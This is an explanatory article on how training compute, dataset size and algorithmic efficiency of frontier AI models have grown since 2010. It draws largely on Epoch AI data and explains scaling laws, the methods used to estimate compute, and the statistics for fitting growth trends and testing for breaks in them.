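# Trends in training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency of frontier AI models since 2010

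## What training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency mean

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers who follow the pace of AI development also track the amount of training data and algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. All three have grown by large factors since 2010. Most of the measurements come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that began work in 2021 and keeps a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, the oldest from 1950.

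People follow these figures because performance has risen fairly predictably with compute and data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the error of language models fell smoothly as compute and data increased, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten).

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with about 175 billion parameters. Before training, the parameters hold random values and the output is noise. Training repeats the same steps many times. The computer runs a stretch of text through the network (the forward pass), which produces, at each position, a probability for every possible next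 token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The computer then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss (the backward pass), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it.

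The first and usually longest stage of training is called pre-training. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and reasoning through further rounds of training. These include reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards successful outputs.

Text data is also measured in tokens. Kaplan and colleagues turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Our World in Data (2026) defines dataset size as the number of distinct examples, counting each once however often the model goes over it. The number of tokens processed during training can be smaller or larger. Epoch AI's table of language datasets gives 370 billion datapoints for GPT-3, whose training run processed 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) report in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the training of Chinchilla, a DeepMind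 model, went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only about an eighth of the available computer code.

### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

For most language models a short rule gives the total. Call the number of parameters N and the number of tokens processed D. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass has two jobs of about that size. It computes how the loss responds to each parameter, which the update needs, and how the loss responds to each intermediate value, which the computer needs in order to carry the calculation back to the layer before. That adds 4N. So each token costs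 about 6N operations, and the whole run costs

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Brown and colleagues applied the rule to GPT-3, which has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They got 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years, to do this.

The rule leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) relates each token to the ones before it. This part grows with the length of text the model processes at once. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it adds under 2% to the rest of the computation for GPT-3, which processes 2,048 tokens at once, but it would equal the rest at about 147,000 tokens for a model of the same width.

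Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a detailed count for models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and their count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP and their count gives 6.3 × 10²³. Their count is about a quarter higher, which is equivalent to less than two months of growth in a series that grows fivefold a year.

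Putting the wrong N into the formula is a worse mistake. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count towards N. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active per token. With the 36 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's table, the active count gives 4.75 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the listed 4.8 × 10²⁴. The full count would give more than ten times as much. When developers keep N and D secret, analysts have to estimate C in other ways.

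### Why data grows with compute

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on a large model and few tokens or on a small model and many, since 6ND is the same either way. To find the better split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers call a fitted formula like this a scaling law, and this one is known as the Chinchilla law. Its constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

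E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable and most sentences could reasonably end in several different words. A loss of 1.69 means that the predictor gives the right token a probability of about 18%, as a geometric average. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Both penalties shrink slowly. Halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times the tokens.

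Gopher is an example of a poor split between model size and training data. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a total predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute, but has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, and its predicted loss is 1.94. Chinchilla also did better when tested, answering 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

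The formula also fixes how the split should change as budgets grow. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and, to keep compute constant, cuts the tokens by 1%. The size penalty falls by about α percent and the data penalty rises by about β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel, so

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore have to fall together, so a larger compute budget has to go toward both more parameters and more tokens. Combined with C = 6ND, this condition makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. A hundredfold increase in compute then requires ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If compute grows 5× a year, data has to grow √5×, or about 2.2×, a year.

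Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents on compute in three ways. They got 0.50 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens with the first, 0.49 and 0.51 with the second, and 0.46 and 0.54 with the third, which used the formula above. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found 0.73 and 0.27, which would mean that data needs to grow only about 1.5× a year under the same growth in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the small size of the earlier models and partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how parameter updates shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every length of training, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

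*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives algebraically that when the exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute grows. That ratio is about 20, the same as Chinchilla's. With the fitted exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, it would still rise by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute.

The law rests on only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of curvature that would favour even smaller models at high compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use of a model may prefer to train a smaller one for longer, because it is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200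 per parameter.

### Efficiency as saved compute

Improvements in methods have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by the compute they save. On a graph of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, each method's curve rises to the right. Performance might be a benchmark score or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combined from many benchmarks. A better method reaches the same performance with less compute, so its curve lies further to the left. Algorithmic progress is this leftward shift over time. A February 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which describes this graph, calls the shift "software progress" because better data contributes to it as well as better algorithms.

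The size of the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain ("compute efficiency gain" in the newsletter). It is the factor by which a developer using the old method would have to increase compute to match the new method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain since some reference date.

In a hypothetical case, a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score in year one. A year later, better methods cut this to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a compute-equivalent gain of 4. The developer then trains a new model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Relative to year-one methods, its effective compute is 4 × 5 × 10²⁵ = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Actual compute has grown 5×, while effective compute has grown 20×.

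The multiplication is valid only if the old and new curves are parallel. Some innovations are scale-dependent, which means they change the curve's slope as well as its position. Their compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of compute, and usually grows with it. For example, a method might save a factor of 4 in small runs and 20 in large ones. The direction of the comparison then matters. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance from the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 performance. These two numbers differ when the curves aren't parallel, but people often conflate them.

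The time it takes for required compute to halve also depends on the chosen level of performance. The same essay cites an analysis by Erdil and Besiroglu in which this time differs by up to a factor of ten between thresholds. Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, fits poorly with the idea of effective compute. It greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance, but it does not necessarily let a developer surpass the larger model.

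### Converting between growth rates

Some authors state growth as a factor per year, others as a doubling time (the time in which a quantity growing at a constant rate doubles) or in OOM per year. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

OOM per year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 / log₁₀ g ≈ 3.61 / log₁₀ g

For g = 5 the logarithm is 0.70, so growth of 5× a year is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, gives the growth of training compute in all three forms. OOMs are convenient because they can be added, whereas growth factors have to be multiplied. In the invented case above, 0.7 OOM from compute and 0.6 OOM from better methods add up to 1.3 OOM, which is the factor of 20.

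Small differences in an annual growth rate become large within a few years. Epoch AI estimates a rate of 5× per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. At the low end, the doubling time is 6.0 months and growth over five years is about 1,000-fold. At the high end, the doubling time is 4.6 months and growth is nearly 8,000-fold.

The growth rate also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets criteria for citations, cost, use, state-of-the-art performance or historical significance, and calls it a frontier model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. The dashboard's figure of 5× a year is for frontier language models since 2020 and is based on the trend in the top five.

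The headline rates in late 2026 are these:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | OOM per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models since 2020 | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | 5.2 months | 0.7 | Epoch AI |
| Training dataset size, language models (listed models to August 2025) | 3.7× | 6.4 months | 0.57 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency, one author's best guess | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 3.6 months | 1.0 | Epoch AI |

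## Where the figures come from

All three rates in the table above come from Epoch AI. The rate for training compute is based on a database of AI models. Many of the compute figures in it are estimates, because developers often do not publish how many FLOP they used. In those cases, Epoch AI's staff estimate the number from technical details in the developer's paper, news reports or the model's performance.

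### The models database

The database grew out of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which gathered 123 "milestone" systems, about three times as many as earlier collections, and divided the history of machine learning into periods by how fast compute grew. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and pass at least one test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onwards had had little time to be cited, so Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement to choose among them. They warned that the collection was biased in several ways and probably contained mistakes.

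The database held 3,545 models by 13 June 2026, according to *Inclusion*, part of Epoch AI's documentation. Epoch AI's *Records* gives a later count of 3,731 models, of which 1,128 are notable. Only 1,429 of these 3,731 models (38%) have a figure for training compute. The inputs for estimating it are often missing too: 64% of entries have a parameter count, 15% a training time and 2% a figure for how efficiently the training run used its chips.

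Epoch AI's staff find models in literature reviews, conference proceedings, benchmark leaderboards, company announcements and news coverage. They also run an automated web search for new releases every week. They aim to add prominent models within days, but lesser-known ones can take months, so counts for the most recent period are too low.

A model in the database counts as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

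- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance.

The staff can also add a model they judge equally notable. DeepMind's system for playing Atari games qualifies because of its citations and performance. A paper on scaling laws for board games does not qualify, since its models were small and were not meant to set a record.

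These criteria have changed over time. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, required only 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion. The database's public page still gives 1,000, but the documentation it links to gives 5,000, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not record the change. Definitions of a frontier model also differ. One copy of the public page uses the ten-largest rule from the previous section, but another Epoch AI copy and the field definitions in *Records* include only the five largest. Comparing two analyses of "notable" or "frontier" models therefore requires checking which version each one used.

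Because cost depends heavily on compute, the cost criterion also selects notable models partly by the quantity that the trend measures. An expensive model qualifies on cost alone, while a cheaper one needs citations, users or a benchmark record. The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model. Selecting models this way may make recent growth among notable models look somewhat steeper than it was.

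Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 and 536 entries. Only 131 language models and 152 vision models date from 2010 to 2018. In all, 215 entries are from before 2010, mostly systems mentioned in textbooks and reviews. Specialised fields such as audio generation are probably less complete in every period. The gaps matter most for the early part of a long trend. Sevilla and colleagues, for example, had just 20 models for 2010 to 2016.

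Even for recent years, the database leaves out many smaller models. Epoch AI warns that, well below the frontier, the true number of published models above a given amount of compute could easily be four times what it projects. These omissions matter less at the frontier, because few organisations can afford the largest training runs and their models attract a lot of attention.

### Ways of estimating training compute

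If a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI staff enter that figure. Otherwise, they prefer to count the operations used in training, and they use hardware records when the model's design is unclear. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains both methods, along with a more speculative one that uses benchmark scores.

All three methods count an operation as one FLOP, whatever its numerical precision. Chips can perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can record more FLOP from the same machines. Part of the measured growth in compute therefore comes from lower-precision operations.

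**Hardware.** This method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is usually 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Take ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work for a single Nvidia V100 chip. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With a utilisation of 0.3, this gives

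2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied the chip-days and the type of chip. Epoch AI assumed the utilisation, and it assumed a 16-bit format because a major company would have used one in 2020. A utilisation of 0.5 would raise the result to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. The number format can matter more. MedBERT, a medical language model, took one V100 a week to train. Its developers did not report the format, and this alone leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the compute estimate.

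**Counting operations.** The rule C ≈ 6ND from the previous section is the short form of this method. The long form adds up the operations layer by layer. Epoch AI demonstrates it on the original Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation:

1. For each token, an attention sublayer takes about 2.6 million operations and a fully connected sublayer about 17 million.
2. The network has six pairs of layers, each with three attention sublayers and two fully connected ones. That makes 6 × (3 × 2.6 million + 2 × 17 million) ≈ 250 million operations.
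3. A final layer gives a score to each of 30,000 possible tokens, which adds 61 million. The forward pass therefore takes about 310 million operations per token.
4. The backward pass takes twice as many again, so the total per token is about 930 million.
5. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The result is about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The attention figure in step 1 looks too low. Each attention sublayer in this network has 16 parallel parts, called heads. Epoch AI's calculation uses an input of 64 numbers per head, but in the Transformer's design each head takes the token's full vector of 1,024 numbers. Using 1,024 in the same formula raises the total by a third, to about 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ with the 213 million parameters that the Transformer's developers reported. An error of a third hardly matters for a trend that covers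 many orders of magnitude.

When a developer publishes enough detail, researchers can use both methods on the same model. Training Meta's Llama 2 70B took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At an assumed utilisation of 0.40, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more. Sevilla and colleagues tried both methods on a few other systems and found that the results differed by up to about a factor of two.

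**Benchmark scores.** If a developer publishes neither a model's design nor its training hardware, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the staff fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using other models whose compute they know. They then find the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score and take the median across benchmarks.

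To test the method, Epoch AI held out models whose compute was known and estimated it from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30% below the true value of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

These estimates make any study of how performance depends on compute circular, because they were calculated from performance. Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of such studies, and the database has a field for filtering them. They can also distort trends over time. Later models tend to score higher for the same compute because methods improve, so a curve fitted to older models will overstate how much compute a newer one used. Some algorithmic progress then appears as growth in compute. Epoch AI limits this problem by fitting its curves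 only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and for the same reason it gave no estimate for Google's later Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also does not use the method on reasoning models, because their scores depend on the extra compute they use for each answer as well as on their training.

### How errors affect a growth rate

Each entry has a confidence label. Since June 2024, the labels have stood for 90% intervals. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 30. Before then, Epoch AI defined the labels only in words, by how many assumptions an estimate needed. A single label covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and describes whichever is least certain.

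Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training hardware or training time, so Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from second-hand reports of both. Taken literally, the label means the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³, about twice the compute of GPT-3, to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The estimate is probably more accurate than this range implies. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts GPT-4 in a middle category, "Low-precision". A statement by Inflection, another developer, also provides a rough check. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. If that model used at least the 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its weaker predecessor, as Epoch AI assumes, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵, about 20% above the estimate.

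Errors this large do much less damage to a growth rate fitted over many years than to one fitted over a few. Suppose compute really grows 5× a year, and an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute for five evenly spaced models a year. Suppose too that every estimate has the same label and that the errors are independent and, on the logarithmic scale, normally distributed. If the label allows an error of L orders of magnitude either way, the 90% interval for the fitted slope is

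± L / √Σ(t − t̄)² OOM per year

where t is a model's release date in years and t̄ is the average date. For 75 models over 15 years the sum is about 1,444, and its square root is 38. For ten models over two years the sum is about 4, and its square root is 2. The fitted growth rates would then fall in these ranges:

| Label on every estimate | 75 models over 15 years | 10 models over two years |
|---|---|---|
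| Confident (factor of 3) | 4.9× to 5.1× | 2.9× to 8.6× |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 4.7× to 5.3× | 1.6× to 16× |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 4.6× to 5.5× | 0.9× to 27× |

Fifteen years of Speculative estimates would still give a usable growth rate. Two years of them would not even establish that compute had grown.

Errors in the same direction are more harmful, because averaging over more models does not remove them. If the estimates start out accurate and drift until they are three times too high, a true growth rate of 5× a year appears as 5.4× if the drift takes 15 years and 8.7× if it takes two. Imputing compute from benchmarks or making a wrong assumption about utilisation in newer data centres could cause such a drift.

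Sevilla and colleagues ran a milder test on their own data, repeatedly resampling the models and multiplying each estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2. That range is narrower than even the Confident label now allows. For 98 models from 2010 to 2022, the 95% interval for the doubling time was 5.0 to 6.2 months. For 16 unusually large models released from late 2015 onwards, it was 7.7 to 17.1 months. Differences in model size unrelated to estimation error also widen such intervals.

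### Declining disclosure

A two-year trend depends on recent models, whose training compute is the hardest to estimate. The *Research and Development* chapter (2026) of the *AI Index*, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Counting operations requires the numbers of parameters and tokens, and the hardware method requires the training time, so both methods lack essential inputs for these models. The chapter adds that comparisons between American and Chinese models in recent years cannot be fully substantiated, because the American developers have not directly reported their compute.

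*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Training data and training compute were among the topics the companies disclosed least about. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025.

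Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition has new questions and includes several companies for the first time, among them xAI, which scored 14. But companies that appeared in both editions also scored lower: Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The questions about compute stayed largely the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports on its website that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for basic information about their models.

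Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models. Epoch AI attributes only one compute figure, for Inflection-2, to a direct report by the developer. Eight models have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Epoch AI listed these eight because of their performance and the hardware available to their developers.

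Some of the published figures rest on long chains of inference. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from its estimate for the earlier and smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoned that Opus 4 was almost certainly trained at a larger scale, and estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. A statement about cost can help a little. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI converted into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

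Outsiders sometimes have to estimate the training compute of 2026 models almost entirely from assumptions. An estimate on the forum LessWrong, under *My picture of the present in AI*, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud at about 10²⁷ FLOP each. The assumed cluster draws 300 megawatts, equivalent to about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and runs for three months at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, which comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Two months at 30% utilisation would give 6 × 10²⁶, and six months at 50% would give 3 × 10²⁷. The estimate is a reasonable guess at what such a company could do with its hardware, but it contains almost no information about the actual training runs.

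Missing figures can bias a trend as well as widen its margin of error. If the models without estimates are among the largest of their year, a line fitted to the others understates recent growth. Imputed figures can overstate it, and developers disclose too little to tell reliably which effect is larger.

### One source behind many

Many publications reuse Epoch AI's data, which anyone may download and republish with credit. The *AI Index* took its figures on notable models from a copy of the database dated 12 February 2026. Our World in Data draws its chart of training dataset sizes from the same database, and *The Economist* has used it too. Some of the older alternatives are no longer separate, because Sevilla and colleagues incorporated parts of three other collections (the Akronomicon, AI Tracker and Computer Progress) with permission from the people who ran them.

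Several publications can agree because they all copied the same estimate. For example, a United Nations University page on the *AI Index* reports that "independently estimated training compute keeps climbing". The estimates are independent of the companies that trained the models, but the university took the finding from Stanford, and Stanford took the data from Epoch AI. The three sources are therefore one piece of evidence.

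Versions of the same report can also give different figures. The PDF of the *AI Index* chapter gives 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives 59 and 35. Stanford HAI cautions that Epoch AI keeps adding both new and older models, so yearly totals change from one edition to the next.

Relying on one organisation is less risky because Epoch AI marks uncertain entries and publishes notes on how it reached many of its figures. Readers can use these notes to find errors like the one in the Transformer example. Under the 2024 guide, reviewers were to look for blatantly wrong values and spot-check new contributors thoroughly, but were not expected to redo all of the work. Outsiders can repeat the arithmetic for any entry with notes, but only the developers could confirm the inputs for the largest closed models.

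## How fast training compute has grown

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 by most measurements, but individual estimates range from under 1.5× to more than 11×. They differ mostly because they cover different periods and count different models, although the lowest and highest also depend heavily on the estimate for a single model.

### The first measurements

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published an influential early estimate in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018). They chose 15 systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. The earliest was AlexNet, an image classifier that University of Toronto researchers built in 2012, and the one that used the most compute was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system. Compute grew about 300,000-fold between the two, doubling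 every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5× a year. (The post first gave 3.5 months, which AI Impacts quotes.) Doubling every 18 months, a common statement of Moore's law, would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period.

Amodei and Hernandez estimated compute from operation counts or hardware records, and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet they could use both methods. Two Nvidia chips running for five and a half days at an assumed 33% utilisation give 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and counting operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Other entries needed more guesswork. The production version of Google's translation system GNMT used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the version with known hardware, but went through it once instead of ten times, so it should have needed 10 to 100 times the compute. They therefore multiplied their hardware estimate by 32, the geometric mean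 of 10 and 100.

A 2019 addendum extended the series back to 1959. Before 2012, compute doubled about every two years, although these older estimates are meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

Sevilla and colleagues reached a lower figure in 2022 with their 123 systems. Training compute doubled every 21 months (95% interval 17 to 29) across the 19 models from 1952 to 2010, and every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) from 2010 to 2022, excluding a group of unusually large models. Starting the fast period in 2012, the year of AlexNet, instead of 2010 hardly changed the result.

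The unusually large models began with an early version of AlphaGo in late 2015 and used roughly 100 times as much compute as others of their time. Their compute doubled only every 9.9 months, which is growth of 2.3× a year. Sevilla and colleagues picked these models out by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced the choice. They said they were not confident in the distinction.

Sevilla and colleagues' data are consistent with OpenAI's figure for the years it covered. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months for 31 models from AlexNet to late 2017, and 4.5 months for 62 models from then until February 2022. The whole period gives 5.7 months, which is slower than either part. This is possible because the two fitted lines do not meet. The earlier line ends near 10²¹ FLOP, and the later one starts near 5 × 10¹⁹, about 20 times lower. When a trend covers only a few years, the models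 at one end can strongly affect its slope. Seven of the 31 early models were giant projects from the last two years of that period, and they made the earlier line steeper.

The same problem can also make growth look slow. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov found in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. He concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Within three years, analysts with overlapping data had published doubling times of 3.4 months and over 24 months, and both figures depended heavily on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

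### Fitting a trend and testing for breaks

A quantity that grows by a constant factor each year follows a straight line when its logarithm is plotted against time. Analysts therefore fit

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

where C is a model's training compute and t its release date in years. Least squares picks the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. Writing y for log₁₀ C, and marking averages with a bar, the slope is

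b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

The slope b is in orders of magnitude per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. Without the logarithm, the newest models would almost entirely determine the fit, because the largest of them took about a billion times as much compute to train as AlexNet.

In 2024 Sevilla and Roldán applied this method at Epoch AI to 333 notable models released between January 2010 and May 2024. They found that training compute grew 4.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. For models released after the 2022 study ended, the estimate was 4.4× a year, with a much wider interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. Their reported prediction errors imply that a typical notable model lies about 1.8 orders of magnitude from the trend line, a factor of roughly 65, so the trend describes the field as a whole but is a poor guide to any one model.

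The intervals come from bootstrapping. Each of 1,000 rounds draws 333 models at random from the 333 in the sample, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then fits a line to the models drawn. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes form the interval. It reflects how much the slope depends on which models are in the sample, but not errors that many compute estimates share.

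To find out whether growth had changed pace, Sevilla and Roldán compared the straight line with three alternatives: a line with a kink, a line that could also jump at the break, and a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising. More flexible curves nearly always fit better, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) supplies one:

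BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of models, and L the likelihood, which is higher when the curve fits the data more closely. A lower BIC is better. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln n, plus a constant. With 333 models, an extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it cuts the mean squared error by more than about 1.7%. Sevilla and Roldán placed the break at the date with the lowest BIC, excluding dates that left fewer than ten models on either side.

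For notable models as a whole, no alternative improved on the straight line's fit enough to justify its extra parameters, as judged by the BIC. The kink raised the BIC by 6, the jump by 9 and the hyperbolic curve by 3. A chi-squared test, however, favoured the kink, with a p-value of about 0.01. Bootstrapping helps to explain the disagreement. The kinked line had the lower BIC in 42% of the resampled datasets, but its break could fall anywhere from November 2013 to October 2023. The interval for growth after the break reached 100,000× a year, an absurd figure that arises when a late break leaves only a few models after it. Sevilla and Roldán kept the straight line but said they could not rule out an acceleration.

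Epoch AI has since extended the series to September 2025, with 428 notable models. The headline growth rate on its page is 4.4× a year, but the regression results there give 4.7×, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. Over ten years, compute estimates based on the two rates would differ by a factor of about two. Release date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute.

### The slowdown around 2018

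For frontier models, defined as those in the top ten by compute at release, Sevilla and Roldán found that training compute grew 5.3× a year (4.9× to 5.7×) between 2010 and May 2024. With only these models, a break in the trend clearly improved the fit. It lowered the BIC in every resampled dataset, usually by far more than the 10 points that statisticians often treat as very strong evidence.

How much growth slowed is harder to determine. It depends on whether the line may jump at the break and on whether the sample includes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, another Go system from 2017. The combinations give these results:

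| Sample | Shape of line | Change in BIC | Growth after the break | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both AlphaGo systems | Kink | −38 | 3.3× a year | 2.8× to 4.1× |
| With both AlphaGo systems | Kink and jump | −44 | 4.4× a year | 3.7× to 5.3× |
| Without them | Kink | −21 | 4.2× a year | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Without them | Kink and jump | −19 | 4.8× a year | 3.8× to 6.0× |

Sevilla and Roldán preferred an estimate of 4.2×, with the break in January 2018, or plausibly anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019. They left out the two AlphaGo systems because most of the compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which is unlike most machine learning. The rate for the whole period is 5.3× with or without the two systems, since they fall near the middle of it. But they are also right beside the break, where two very high points make growth look faster beforehand and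 slower afterwards. Even with them in the sample, 3.3× is a low estimate, because the line with a jump has a better BIC and gives 4.4×.

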